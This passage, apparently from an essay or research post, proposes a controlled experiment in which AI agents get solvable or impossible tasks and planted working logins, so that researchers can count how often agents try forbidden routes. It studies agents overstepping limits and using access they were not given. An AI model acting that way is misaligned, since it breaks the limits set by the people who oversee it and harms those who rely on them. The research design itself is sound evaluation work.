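A controlled experiment could separate the two better than these incidents do. Researchers could randomly assign copies of one model either solvable or impossible tasks, with the same time limit and a simulated internet, and count how many try a forbidden route. That would measure the effect of being blocked. They could then leave some working logins where half of the agents could find them. If the logins made only success more common, access would be affecting *s*. If they also made agents more likely to try, even a well-behaved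 agent's record without logins would be a poor guide to what it would do with them.
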